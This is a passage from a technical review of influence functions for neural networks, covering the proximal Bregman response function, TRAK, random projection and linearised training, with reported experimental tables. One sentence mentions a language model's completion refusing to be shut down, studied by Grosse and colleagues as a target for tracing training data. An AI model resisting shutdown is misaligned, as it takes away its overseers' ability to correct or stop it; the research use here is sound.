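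$$\tfrac12(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top G(\theta-\hat\theta)-\tfrac1n\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)^\top(\theta-\hat\theta)+\tfrac\lambda2\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2,$$

and setting its gradient to zero gives

$$\theta-\hat\theta=\tfrac1n(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

This is the damped Gauss–Newton influence estimate. Grosse and colleagues reach the same formula by differentiating the PBRF with respect to the example's extra weight and evaluating at zero. The Gauss–Newton matrix is exact here because the Bregman divergence has zero slope at the old outputs, which removes the Hessian's other part, $Q$.

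In the four-number example with $\lambda=0$, removing the 6 moves the PBRF to the true mean of the remaining numbers, 2, but moves the linearised version only to the ordinary influence estimate, 2.25. In the full PBRF, the curvature of the removed example's loss cancels the curvature of its Bregman term. Linearising the loss removes its curvature, so the Bregman term's curvature is no longer cancelled.

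### The steps on the W-shaped loss

The W-shaped loss, with minima at $-1$ and $1$, shows how the parts can compare in size. Suppose the original run started at $t=0.005$ and stopped at $0.3$ on its way to 1, and that removing some data adds a tilt of $0.01t$. With $\lambda=1$, the stages end here:

| Stage | Final $t$ | Distance from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Cold-start retraining | −1.005 | – |
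| Warm-start retraining | 0.995 | 2.00 |
| Proximal retraining | 0.662 | 0.33 |
| PBRF | 0.29147 | 0.37 |
| Linearised PBRF | 0.29153 | 0.00006 |

The tilt moves the hilltop past the original starting point, so the cold start ends in the other valley. The warm start continues the original training, which had stopped before convergence. Linearisation error is negligible compared with these two effects, and the influence estimate of the shift, $-0.0085$, almost exactly matches the PBRF. But models trained to convergence in the right-hand valley differ by only $-0.005$ with and without the data, while the cold-start runs differ by about $-2$.

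The linearisation error is so small mainly because damping keeps the model's parameters almost unchanged. Without damping ($\lambda=0$), the PBRF shifts by $-0.1$ and the linear estimate by only $-0.056$, missing 44% of the change.

The sizes of the proximity and non-convergence gaps also depend on the order of the steps. If we replaced the training loss before adding the pull, the proximity gap would shrink from 0.33 to 0.09 and the non-convergence gap would grow from 0.37 to 0.80. Both changes curb the unfinished training, so most of that effect is counted in the gap for whichever change comes first.

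### What the experiments found

Bae and colleagues trained each network on all the data, then removed 20 randomly chosen training examples one at a time. Each warm-started stage trained for half the length of the original run. The cold-start runs trained for one and a half times the original length, so that the total amount of training matched. They started from the same initial parameters as the original run and at first used the same batch order. The table gives the average distance between the networks' outputs on the training data for some of the models.

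| Model and data | Warm-start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Multilayer perceptron, concrete | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Multilayer perceptron, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
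| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Transformer, Penn Treebank text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

By this measure, linearisation error accounts for almost none of the disagreement. It is by far the largest in the small transformer language model, where it makes up about 3% of the sum of the five distances.

However, these distances alone do not prove that the tangent is accurate. Removing one example from thousands may barely move the PBRF, in which case even a linear estimate that was wrong by half would be very close to it. So the next table also gives the Pearson correlation between the change in test loss that influence functions estimated and the change that each kind of retraining produced, on a tenth of MNIST.

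| Network | Cold-start retraining | Warm-start retraining | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Influence estimates agree strongly with the PBRF whether they use the Gauss–Newton matrix or the full Hessian. With the full Hessian, Bae and colleagues found correlations between 0.85 and 0.98 on four datasets. The estimates sometimes ranked the examples less accurately. LeNet's Spearman correlation with the PBRF was 0.52, so a few large effects probably produced most of its Pearson correlation of 0.93.

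The retraining columns are much noisier. With 20 removals, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.23. The Pearson correlation of $-0.55$ is weak evidence that the estimates get the direction of the effects wrong, because the Spearman correlation for the same comparison was 0.01 and an appendix to the paper gives the Pearson figure as $-0.10$. Randomly chosen examples also have smaller effects than the highly influential ones that Koh and Liang removed, and the results were not averaged over seeds. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from noise in the retraining rather than bias in the estimates.

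A further experiment supports the estimates more directly. Bae and colleagues continued training the multilayer perceptron twice from the same parameters, once with all the data and once without the chosen example, and took the difference between the two results. This removes most of the effect of the extra training while keeping the real training loss. The Pearson correlation with influence estimates was much higher than for warm-start retraining alone:

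| Dataset | Warm-start retraining | Difference of two continued runs | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| MNIST | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

I find this evidence more persuasive than the agreement with the PBRF because it does not rely on an objective designed to match the formula. It suggests that warm-start tests without a control run made influence functions look worse than they are, but it does not show that the estimates would predict the results of cold-start retraining.

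### What makes the linearisation error larger or smaller

Bae and colleagues then varied the perceptron and its training on MNIST. More damping reduced the linearisation error, as it does in the W-shaped example. It also reduced the solver error, because the linear system became easier to solve, but it increased the proximity gap. More weight decay reduced all five parts of the gap to retraining, and longer training reduced the non-convergence gap.

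Linearisation error and the warm-start gap both rose sharply as the share of data removed grew. The finding that linearisation error hardly matters therefore applies to removing single examples, and is weak evidence about removing a tenth of a dataset.

Widening the network from 16 to 8,192 units reduced the linearisation error, while Basu and colleagues had found that correlation with retraining fell with width. Both findings can be true. Linearisation error is the difference between the PBRF and its linear approximation, and a wide network's outputs stay closer to linear as its parameters move. The correlation with retraining also depends on damping, incomplete convergence and the randomness of training, any of which can get worse with width even as the linear approximation improves. Depth, which Basu and colleagues had also blamed, had no strong relationship with any of the five parts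 of the gap.

### The PBRF as a yardstick

Later researchers adopted the PBRF as a ground truth, partly because it takes much less training than retraining from scratch for every removal. It is particularly suitable for comparing solvers because it already includes the damping and starts from the same trained model. Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, used it to check rules for choosing the settings of LiSSA, the stochastic series that Koh and Liang introduced to influence functions. Without such rules, practitioners would have to find these settings by trial and error. The rules set the step size from the largest eigenvalue of the Gauss–Newton matrix and the minimum batch size from the ratio of its trace to that eigenvalue. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with a damping of 5, Klochkov and Liu recommend a step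 size of 0.0005 and at least 1,000 steps.

Grosse and colleagues used the PBRF to test EK-FAC on a language model with 810 million parameters. For five completions, including the refusal to be shut down, they compared estimates of how training sequences influenced the model's loss with the PBRF values. EK-FAC's estimates correlated with those values about as well as LiSSA's did, and both did better than the plain inner product of gradients. The same pattern appeared on small regression and image datasets, where the researchers could minimise the PBRF objective accurately. On the language model they could only approximate the minimum with many training steps, so some of the remaining disagreement may come from errors in the PBRF values. They did not repeat the test on the 52-billion-parameter model that produced their most striking examples.

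For groups of examples, comparison with the PBRF shows errors in size that a correlation would hide. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, removed 100 random groups from the training data of each of several models and predicted the change in loss on 100 test examples. The standard estimate, which adds up the members' scores, ranked the groups accurately but predicted the sizes of the changes less accurately. Rescaling each group's estimate to account for the removed examples' curvature improved the predicted sizes on every model. The median $R^2$ was then 0.891 on a logistic regression that distinguishes dogs from fish, with 30% of the data removed, and 0.965 on a ResNet-9 with 1% removed. Splitting each group into two clusters and rescaling them separately raised these figures to 0.945 and 0.975. Because a logistic regression's outputs are already linear in its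 parameters, a large removal can cause noticeable error even when there is no neural network to linearise.

### Removing and adding edges in a graph

*Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* extends the PBRF from training examples to the connections between them. A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations, by passing information along the edges. Deleting a citation changes the parameters the network learns. It also changes the information that reaches each node, even if the parameters stay the same.

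The modified objective keeps the Bregman and damping terms. In place of the loss on one removed example, it raises the loss on the original graph and lowers the loss on the edited one. Linearising it gives the usual formula with a different gradient:

$$\Delta\theta\approx\frac1n(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\sum_v\big[\nabla L_v(\text{original graph})-\nabla L_v(\text{edited graph})\big],$$

where the sum covers the labelled training nodes. A separate term then estimates the direct effect of the edit on the information passing through the network. On the Cora citation graph, the direct effect was about as large as the effect of the parameter change, and the two had little correlation. Earlier influence functions for graphs left it out.

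The new estimates had correlations of up to 0.95 with the effects found by minimising the method's own PBRF objective, and reached 0.84 when 100 edges were added at once. An earlier method, GIF, had correlations of only 0.09 and 0.14 on two of the measures, but these figures are not directly comparable because GIF's estimates were compared with the effects of retraining on the edited graph. The new method's correlation also includes the direct effect of the edit, which needs no retraining.

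Training on the edited graphs is a fairer test. Edits chosen to lower the validation loss raised test accuracy from 81.0% to 82.1% on Cora, from 69.3% to 69.6% on CiteSeer and from 75.6% to 76.4% on PubMed. Edits chosen by GIF gave no improvement. The scores therefore seem somewhat useful for real training, but the gains on CiteSeer and PubMed are smaller than the reported uncertainty, and all three gains are smaller than a correlation of 0.95 might suggest.

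### Which uses need evidence from retraining

Bae and colleagues argue that most uses of influence functions do not depend on exact leave-one-out retraining. The argument is convincing for finding mislabelled data, because a label that the model can fit only by distorting its other predictions is suspicious regardless of what retraining would produce. They gave random labels to 10% of a set of MNIST images and ranked every image by its influence on its own loss. The top 20% by PBRF score contained more than 80% of the corrupted images, and the influence estimates also did much better than random inspection.

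*Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (2026) uses the same property to look for bad prompts. Its scores are large when a model could fit an example only by changing predictions that it makes consistently on ordinary code. This depends on the model as it currently is, so the PBRF is the right comparison.

Other uses depend on what a new training run would do. These include choosing data for the next model, estimating the damage from deleting a source, and paying data owners according to their contribution. Agreement with the PBRF is not enough for these uses, because the PBRF excludes the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps by design. A method could match the PBRF perfectly and still predict little about a model trained from scratch. Sindlinger and colleagues cite this change of target, from retraining to the PBRF, as one of their reasons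 for testing influence scores with separately trained models.

Research on how language models generalise falls between these cases. Grosse and colleagues say they did not test how well the PBRF captures the training phenomena they want to understand. They expect influence functions to miss large reorganisations of a network during training, because the PBRF stays close to the finished model.

They also infer from the size of the scores that the model learned the eight completions they plotted from many sequences together. A score of 1 means that adding one more copy of a sequence would raise the log-probability of the whole completion by 1. No sequence reached this for any of the eight completions, and few exceeded 0.1. But damping shrinks the estimated effects in directions of low curvature, and comparing the estimates with the PBRF would not show this because the PBRF also has a damping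 term. A sequence could therefore affect a real training run more than its score suggests.

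## TRAK, which treats the trained network as a logistic regression

TRAK linearises the network's outputs around the trained parameters, as the Gauss–Newton matrix does. It then compresses the gradients until the resulting matrix is small enough to invert directly rather than approximate. The name is short for Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel. The kernel is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures the similarity of two inputs by the inner product of their gradients, and "after" means at the end of training. Park and colleagues designed TRAK to score well on the LDS, which uses networks trained from scratch on random subsets of the data as ground truth.

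### One output per example

For a classifier that gives the correct class probability $p$, TRAK works with the log-odds

$$f=\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which are 0 at $p=0.5$ and about 4.6 at $p=0.99$. The cross-entropy loss $-\log p$ equals $\log(1+e^{-f})$. This is the loss of a logistic regression with score $f$, and it is convex in $f$.

TRAK linearises the log-odds, so the tangent approximates only the network and the logistic loss stays exact. Park and colleagues argue against linearising the loss itself because it is highly nonlinear in the parameters.

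A single output loses no information when there are two classes, but with more it leaves out how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong answers, which distorts the curvature. If a model gives each of three equally common classes a probability of 1/3, the curvature computed from the log-odds, averaged over the labels, is half the true curvature, so influence estimates are twice as large as they should be. With ten such classes, each given a probability of 1/10, they are nine times as large.

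### Gradients as features

The next step replaces the log-odds with their tangent,

$$f(z;\theta)\approx f(z;\hat\theta)+g(z)^\top(\theta-\hat\theta),\qquad g(z)=\nabla_\theta f(z;\hat\theta).$$

Substituting this linear approximation into the training loss gives a logistic regression whose features are the gradients $g_i=g(z_i)$, with a fixed offset for each example. This problem is convex, and $\hat\theta$ also solves it if training reached a minimum. However, the approximation is accurate only near $\hat\theta$, and a network trained from scratch on other data may end up far from it, with different gradients.

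This regression has one feature for every parameter of the network. TRAK shortens each gradient $g_i$ to $\phi_i=P^\top g_i$, where $P$ is a random matrix with $k$ columns. Park and colleagues used between 1,000 and 20,000 columns. Even with $k=1{,}024$, $P$ would take up more than a terabyte for a network with 300 million parameters, so their software generates the entries when needed instead of storing them.

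The TRAK paper justifies the projection with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, by which random projections approximately preserve the inner products of a set of vectors. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, object that influence scores also depend on the inverse of a curvature matrix, which the lemma does not cover. For example, suppose two unit gradients lie along perpendicular axes, and the matrix is diagonal with curvature 1 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second. The second gradient has an influence of 100 on itself and 0 on the first. Projecting the gradients and the matrix onto the diagonal between the axes changes both values to 0.99.

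Hu and colleagues prove that without damping, a projection to $k$ dimensions preserves all influence scores only if $k$ is at least the rank of the curvature matrix. In a large network, this rank is usually close to the number of training examples. Park and colleagues used 20,000 dimensions for the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 and 15,000 for the 1.2 million images of ImageNet, which is too few to preserve all the scores exactly.

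Damping lowers the requirement. The relevant number is then the effective dimension,

$$d_\lambda=\sum_j\frac{h_j}{h_j+\lambda},$$

where $h_j$ are the eigenvalues of the curvature matrix and $\lambda$ is the damping. A matrix with 100 eigenvalues of 10 and 4,900 of 0.001 has rank 5,000, but at $\lambda=0.1$ its effective dimension is only about 148. The projection can lose the small eigenvalues because damping has already made them nearly irrelevant.

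Preserving the scores more accurately does not always make them more useful. Park and colleagues found that the LDS first rose with $k$ and then fell, and they suspect that a low dimension also acts as regularisation. Hu and colleagues found that the damping $\lambda$ that most reduces the effect of the projection error is usually too strong for a good LDS. They recommend choosing the $\lambda$ that gives the best LDS at a large $k$, and then setting $k$ to between 10 and 100 times the effective dimension.

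### The leave-one-out formula

For a logistic regression, a single Newton step from the trained parameters gives a good estimate of leave-one-out retraining. Let $\Phi$ be the matrix with rows $\phi_i^\top$, and let $R$ be the diagonal matrix with entries $p_i(1-p_i)$, the curvature of each example's loss. The estimated contribution of example $i$ to the log-odds of a test example $z$ is

$$\frac{\phi(z)^\top(\Phi^\top R\,\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i}{1-h_i}\,(1-p_i),\qquad h_i=p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi_i^\top(\Phi^\top R\,\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i.$$

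A positive score means the example made the correct answer more likely. The factor $1-p_i$ is the size of the loss's slope, so an example the network predicts with 99% confidence counts a fiftieth as much as one at 50%. The denominator corrects for the example's leverage $h_i$. Without the denominator, the formula is the Gauss–Newton influence estimate for the projected regression.

TRAK leaves out both $R$ and the denominator, because neither improved the results. This gives the scores of all training examples from one model,

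$$\tau(z)=\phi(z)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top Q,$$

where $Q$ is the diagonal matrix with entries $1-p_i$.

### Averaging and thresholding

The scores depend on the random seed, so TRAK averages over $M$ networks, each trained on a different random subset of the data. Subsets help with near-duplicates, because removing one copy may change nothing while the other remains, but its effect is visible in subsets that contain only that copy. TRAK averages $Q$ and the rest of the formula separately, then multiplies the two averages.

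The last step, soft thresholding, moves every score towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the smallest to zero. It is used because a prediction often depends on only a few training examples. It reduces noise but also shrinks the scores that remain. Thresholding raised the LDS on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but not on two binary classification tasks.

To find out which parts of the formula matter, Park and colleagues changed one or two at a time on CIFAR-2, a two-class subset of CIFAR-10, without thresholding:

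| Version | LDS |
|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.499 |
| With the leverage denominator | 0.499 |
| With $R$ | 0.403 |
| With $R$ and the leverage denominator | 0.430 |
| Multiplying by $Q$ before averaging | 0.416 |
| Without $Q$ | 0.391 |
| Without the inverse matrix | 0.056 |

The inverse matrix matters most by far. Including $R$ makes the scores worse, which is odd because the derivation calls for it. One possible reason is that $R$ is close to zero for examples the network predicts confidently, so these examples add almost no curvature. This leaves small eigenvalues that amplify noise, and TRAK has no explicit damping to limit this effect.

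### The results from 2023

Park and colleagues compared TRAK with several earlier methods. These included the influence function, computed with the stochastic series that Koh and Liang used, and datamodels, which trains thousands of networks on random subsets and fits a linear regression to their outputs. The table gives the LDS, with the number of trained networks in brackets. QNLI is a language task in which a model predicts whether a sentence answers a question.

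| Dataset | TRAK | Datamodels | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 0.203 (5) | 0.162 (1,000) | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.271 (20) | 0.199 (5,000) | 0.037 (1) |
| QNLI | 0.416 (10) | 0.344 (20,000) | 0.114 (1) |
| ImageNet | 0.188 (100) | 0.145 (30,000) | 0.037 (20) |

Datamodels can outperform TRAK with even more networks, but few people have the compute to train that many large models. TRAK can also use several checkpoints from the same training run as separate networks. On CIFAR-10, 100 checkpoints from five runs gave an LDS of 0.329, compared with 0.355 for 100 independent runs.

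The gap between TRAK and influence functions is harder to interpret because Park and colleagues computed influence functions for the last layer only. With more layers, the solver diverged or ran out of memory. When they restricted TRAK to the last layer as well, its LDS on QNLI fell from 0.589 to 0.195, about the same as an influence function. On CIFAR-2, TRAK with a single network scored only 0.096. Most of its advantage therefore seems to come from using the gradients of every layer and averaging over many networks, which are both practical because the projected matrix is small.

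### Later tests

Tests from 2025 and 2026 have been less favourable to TRAK. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of CIFAR-10 and compared the predicted and actual losses of a ResNet-9. The best existing methods, including TRAK, reached a correlation of about 0.25, while Ilyas and Engstrom's own method, which differentiates through training, reached 0.96. On a Gemma-2B language model, the existing methods did no better than chance. The test puts TRAK at a disadvantage because it measures predictions for one particular run, whereas TRAK's averaging suits it to predicting the average run. Still, a correlation of 0.25 is low for such a small change to the data.

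Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* that scalable approximations such as TRAK often align poorly with retraining. TRAK's remaining advantage is that it takes less computation. Once it has projected the training gradients, it needs one more gradient per network for each new test example, while the method of Ilyas and Engstrom needs another pass back through the whole training run.

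Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found that TRAK misses most of the relevant documents when many teach the same function. They fine-tuned a language model with 4 billion parameters on invented functions that each return a fixed value, then asked for the values in a format absent from the training documents. If $N$ documents teach a function, a perfect method ranks those $N$ first. TRAK recovered about 90% of the relevant documents when there was one per function, but less than 10% when there were 50. EK-FAC's recall fell only from 70% to 45%. When they added irrelevant documents that copied the format of the questions, TRAK's recall dropped almost to zero.

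Yu and colleagues trace part of the problem to the factor $1-p$, which almost erases the words that a model predicts confidently, including the ones that state the fact. They tested this on FTRACE-TREX, a benchmark of real facts, by deleting the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retraining. Accuracy on the facts fell by 8% with the standard scores and by 40% without $Q$. (Park and colleagues had reported a 34% drop with $Q$ on the same benchmark, so the result seems to depend heavily on details of the set-up.)

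On CIFAR-2, however, removing $Q$ lowered the LDS. Both findings may be right because they concern different removals. If 50 documents state the same fact, the model predicts each one confidently because of the other 49. Deleting one changes little, and its small $1-p$ correctly reflects this. Deleting all 50 removes the fact, but the sum of their near-zero scores underestimates that effect.

### How large each error is

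Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, worked out how the error from each step scales with the size of the problem. They compared TRAK with exact leave-one-out retraining in two extreme cases. The test example is the removed training example in the matching case, and an independent draw from the same distribution in the unrelated case.

Let $n$ be the number of training examples, $d$ the number of parameters and $B$ the length of the true parameter vector, which is large in a large model. Leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, the sizes are:

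| Quantity | Matching | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| True influence | $B^2/n$ | $B/n$ |
| Linearisation error | $B^2/n$ | $B/n$ |
| Error of the leave-one-out formula | $B^2/n^{3/2}$ | $B/n^{3/2}$ |
| Score after projection | $(B^2/n)\cdot k/d$ | $(B/n)\cdot\sqrt{k/d}$ |

The linearisation error is of the same order as the influence, so more training data does not shrink it relative to the influence. But the linearised scores are still about $B$ times as large for matching examples as for unrelated ones. The leave-one-out formula adds almost no further error, since its error is smaller than the influence by a factor of about $\sqrt n$.

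Projection shrinks large influences by a larger factor than small ones. If the curvature is the same in every direction and each gradient has 200 independent coordinates of typical size 1, the inner product of a gradient with itself is a sum of 200 squares, or about 200. For two unrelated gradients, the 200 terms have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving a typical size of $\sqrt{200}$, or about 14. After projection to 50 dimensions, the two values are about 50 and 7, so their ratio falls from 14 to 7.

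Unrelated examples can score as highly as matching ones unless $k$ is much larger than $d/B^2$. Averaging complete scores over $M$ networks with independent projections relaxes this condition by replacing $k$ with $Mk$. TRAK averages $Q$ separately, which adds a bias that more networks do not remove, but Tong and colleagues find that the difference in order between the two cases remains.

### A simulation with three classes

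They checked the theory on a three-class model with 100 input features and 200 parameters, using 100 matching pairs and 1,000 unrelated ones. The table compares the absolute influences of the two groups. Its second column gives the 5% quantile for matching pairs, which 95% of them exceed, and its third gives the 95% quantile for unrelated pairs. A ratio above 1 means a single threshold could separate the two groups with at most about 5% of each on the wrong side.

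| Score | Matching, 5% quantile | Unrelated, 95% quantile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True influence | 0.111 | 0.067 | 1.66 |
| After linearisation | 0.180 | 0.121 | 1.49 |
| After the leave-one-out formula | 0.180 | 0.121 | 1.49 |
| Projected to 75% of dimensions | 0.135 | 0.096 | 1.42 |
| Projected to 50% | 0.081 | 0.073 | 1.11 |
| Projected to 25% | 0.042 | 0.047 | 0.89 |
| Projected to 10% | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.42 |

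Linearisation makes both quantiles 1.6 to 1.8 times too large but hardly changes their ratio. Projecting to a quarter of the dimensions makes the groups overlap, and projecting to a tenth makes them overlap severely. With only 100 matching pairs, each 5% quantile depends on about five of them, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but they clearly trend downward.

The model is a softmax regression, whose loss is convex, so neither negative curvature nor multiple minima can explain the linearisation error. Most of the error probably comes from using a single output. The earlier calculation gave a factor of 2 when the three classes are equally likely, and the factor is smaller for more confident predictions. Linearising all the logits separately, as the Gauss–Newton matrix does, would reproduce the retrained parameters exactly, because this model's logits are already linear in the parameters.

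Tong and colleagues also fitted a softmax regression with 1,800 parameters to compressed CIFAR-10 images and ranked 100 training images by their influence on each of 100 test images. The most harmful training image was the one whose removal would most raise the log-odds of the correct answer. Linearised scores identified it for 74 test images, but put the five most harmful in the right order for only six. TRAK identified the most harmful image for 68 test images with 1,350 dimensions, 44 with 900 and 26 with 450. With 450 dimensions, the ten images it ranked as most harmful included an average of 34% of the true ten, compared with 10% by chance.

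TRAK scores are therefore suitable for finding a few strongly influential examples if $k$ is large enough. Exact rankings are unreliable even before projection, and the sizes of the scores can't be used to estimate how much a prediction would change.

The main theorems cover only models with fewer parameters than training examples, whereas TRAK's usual targets have far more. For example, Park and colleagues projected a language model with 300 million parameters to 4,000 dimensions, about one for every 75,000 parameters. Tong and colleagues expect a similar loss from projection in such models if training penalises large parameters, but their argument assumes that no direction has much less curvature than the others. Hu and colleagues found that the eigenvalues fall off quickly in three models, including a ResNet-9. This makes the effective dimension much smaller than $d$, so with damping a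 strong projection should do less damage than the ratio $k/d$ suggests.

### Two measures of linearisation error

A linearisation error can be as large as the influence and still fit Bae and colleagues' finding that linearisation contributed almost nothing to the disagreement with retraining. They compared the error with the other gaps that contribute to that disagreement, while Tong and colleagues compare it with the influence of one example, which can be negligible beside those gaps.

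The two papers also differ in what they linearise. Bae and colleagues start from the PBRF, which already omits the network's second derivatives, while Tong and colleagues start from actual retraining, so their error includes the effect of dropping those derivatives. In Bae and colleagues' breakdown, this effect belongs to the non-convergence gap, even if the network has converged. The warm-start and proximity gaps do not arise in Tong and colleagues' theory, which has no damping and assumes that the curvature stays positive between the original minimum and the retrained one.

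## Training networks so that their linearisation stays valid

TRAK linearises a network only after training, so the linearisation can become inaccurate when retraining moves the parameters elsewhere. The alternative is to change the model rather than the estimate, by linearising the network before training and then either training the linearised model itself or keeping the network close to it. This makes influence estimates more reliable, but the model may learn less.

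### A network that is linear in its parameters

Let $\theta_0$ be the parameters before training, either random or pretrained. The linearised network has the outputs

$$u^{\text{lin}}(x,\theta)=u(x,\theta_0)+J(x)(\theta-\theta_0),$$

where $J(x)$ contains the first derivatives of the outputs at $\theta_0$. Training changes $\theta$ but not $J(x)$. The outputs can still depend on the input $x$ in complicated ways, because $J(x)$ comes from the full network. Training minimises

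$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell_i\big(u^{\text{lin}}(x_i,\theta)\big)+\frac\lambda2\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2.$$

Because the outputs are linear in the parameters, squared error and cross-entropy are convex in them, as in the derivation of the Gauss–Newton matrix. The penalty adds $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue of the Hessian, which leaves exactly one minimum, and every run that converges ends there. The loss therefore has no negative curvature or flat directions, and retraining can't jump to a different minimum. Like weight decay and unlike damping, the penalty also applies to retraining, so it creates no gap between the estimate and the ground truth. The remaining error comes from treating a removal as a small step.

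TRAK takes its neural tangent kernel (NTK) from the trained network. Here the kernel uses the derivatives at $\theta_0$:

$$K(x,x')=J(x)J(x')^\top.$$

A small gradient step on $x'$ changes the output on $x$ by an amount proportional to $K(x,x')$. In the linearised network the kernel never changes, and for squared error it determines the trained model completely. With one output per example, the trained network predicts

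$$u(x,\theta_0)+k(x)^\top(K+n\lambda I)^{-1}(y-u_0),$$

where $k(x)$ lists the kernel values between $x$ and the training inputs, $K$ is the kernel matrix of the training set, $y$ the targets and $u_0$ the outputs before training.

### When an ordinary network stays close

The network that multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$ illustrates the penalty's effect. Training starts at $a=b=0.5$, where an input of 1 gives an output of 0.25, and the target is 1.

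| Penalty $\lambda$ | Change in each parameter, network | Change, linearised | Final output, network | Output, linearised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.475 | 0.625 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.294 | 0.250 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.038 | 0.036 | 0.290 | 0.286 |

With the strongest penalty, the network and its linearisation make nearly the same predictions, but neither has learned much. Without a penalty, the network would reach the target at $a=b=1$, and its kernel, $a^2+b^2$, would grow from 0.5 to 2, while the linearised network's kernel would stay at 0.5.

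Making a network very wide also keeps it close to its linearisation. Suppose a network sums $m$ hidden units and divides by $\sqrt m$. To change the output by 1, each unit only needs to move by about $1/\sqrt m$. If the units are smooth, their curvature then adds only about $1/\sqrt m$ to the output, and this contribution shrinks to zero as $m$ grows. Researchers call this lazy training. A narrower network can be lazy too. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) uses a single scaling constant to control how much the hidden layers change during training.

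Light fine-tuning may keep the parameters close to their pretrained values, but it isn't guaranteed to. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning does not always stay in the linear regime, and that penalising distance from the pretrained weights can keep it there.

### Why convexity is not enough

Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime*, used the kernel to compute leave-one-out effects for wide networks with two layers. They trained only the first layer, with squared error and a penalty on distance from the start. In their convention $\lambda$ weighs the penalty against the summed loss, so the key matrix is $M=(K+\lambda I)^{-1}$. If $m_i$ is its $i$-th column and $m_{ii}$ its $i$-th diagonal entry, the prediction without example $i$ is

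$$k(x)^\top\Big(M-\frac{m_im_i^\top}{m_{ii}}\Big)y.$$

A single matrix inversion therefore gives the result of every leave-one-out retraining, with no Taylor expansion in the data weights.

They tested this on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 5,000 training images each. As the width rose from 10,000 to 80,000 units, the Pearson correlation with actual retraining rose from 0.977 to 0.996 on MNIST and from 0.968 to 0.996 on CIFAR-10. The Spearman correlation on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.86 to 0.96. Their plots of the widest networks show the 40 most influential images, whose effects are easier to predict than those of typical images.

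The ordinary influence formula can still fail in this setting. It uses the model's error on example $i$ while that example is in the training set, but the effect of a removal depends on the error once the example is gone. A wide network with a weak penalty fits every training example almost perfectly, so the first error is close to zero even when the second is large. For squared error, the ratio of the two is $\lambda m_{ii}$, which equals one minus the example's leverage. It is at most

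$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\lambda_{\min}},$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. If $\lambda_{\min}=1$ and $\lambda=0.1$, the formula captures at most about 9% of the effect, apart from a usually small second-order term.

This is the same error as in the four-number example, but the leverage there was a quarter and here it is over 90%. One reason weight decay helped in Basu and colleagues' experiments is that a stronger penalty lowers each example's leverage, which reduces this error. Zhang and Zhang also found larger relative errors for training images unlike most of the others.

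### A linear system the size of the dataset

The inverse Hessian has a row for every parameter, even when the training set is small. *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models* (Sun and Valaee, 2026) replaces it with a system that has one unknown for each output on each remaining training example.

Their approach follows from the condition for a minimum. Let $g$ list the slopes of the loss with respect to the outputs on all $n$ training examples, and let $J$ stack the derivatives of those outputs. At the trained parameters $\hat\theta$, the gradient of the penalised loss is zero, so

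$$\hat\theta-\theta_0=-\frac{1}{n\lambda}J^\top g.$$

The same condition holds after retraining on the $n_r$ remaining examples, with new slopes $g'_r$. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the change in the parameters has the form $J^\top\Delta\alpha$. Writing $f$ for the removed examples and $r$ for the remaining ones, the two parts of $\Delta\alpha$ are

$$\Delta\alpha_f=\frac{g_f}{n\lambda},\qquad \Delta\alpha_r=-\frac1\lambda\Big(\frac{g'_r}{n_r}-\frac{g_r}{n}\Big).$$

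The trained model already supplies $\Delta\alpha_f$. Only $g'_r$ is unknown, because it depends on the outputs after retraining. A tangent approximates it:

$$g'_r\approx g_r+B_r\big(K_{rr}\Delta\alpha_r+K_{rf}\Delta\alpha_f\big).$$

The bracket is the change in the remaining examples' outputs, and $B_r$ is the curvature of their losses with respect to those outputs. Substituting gives

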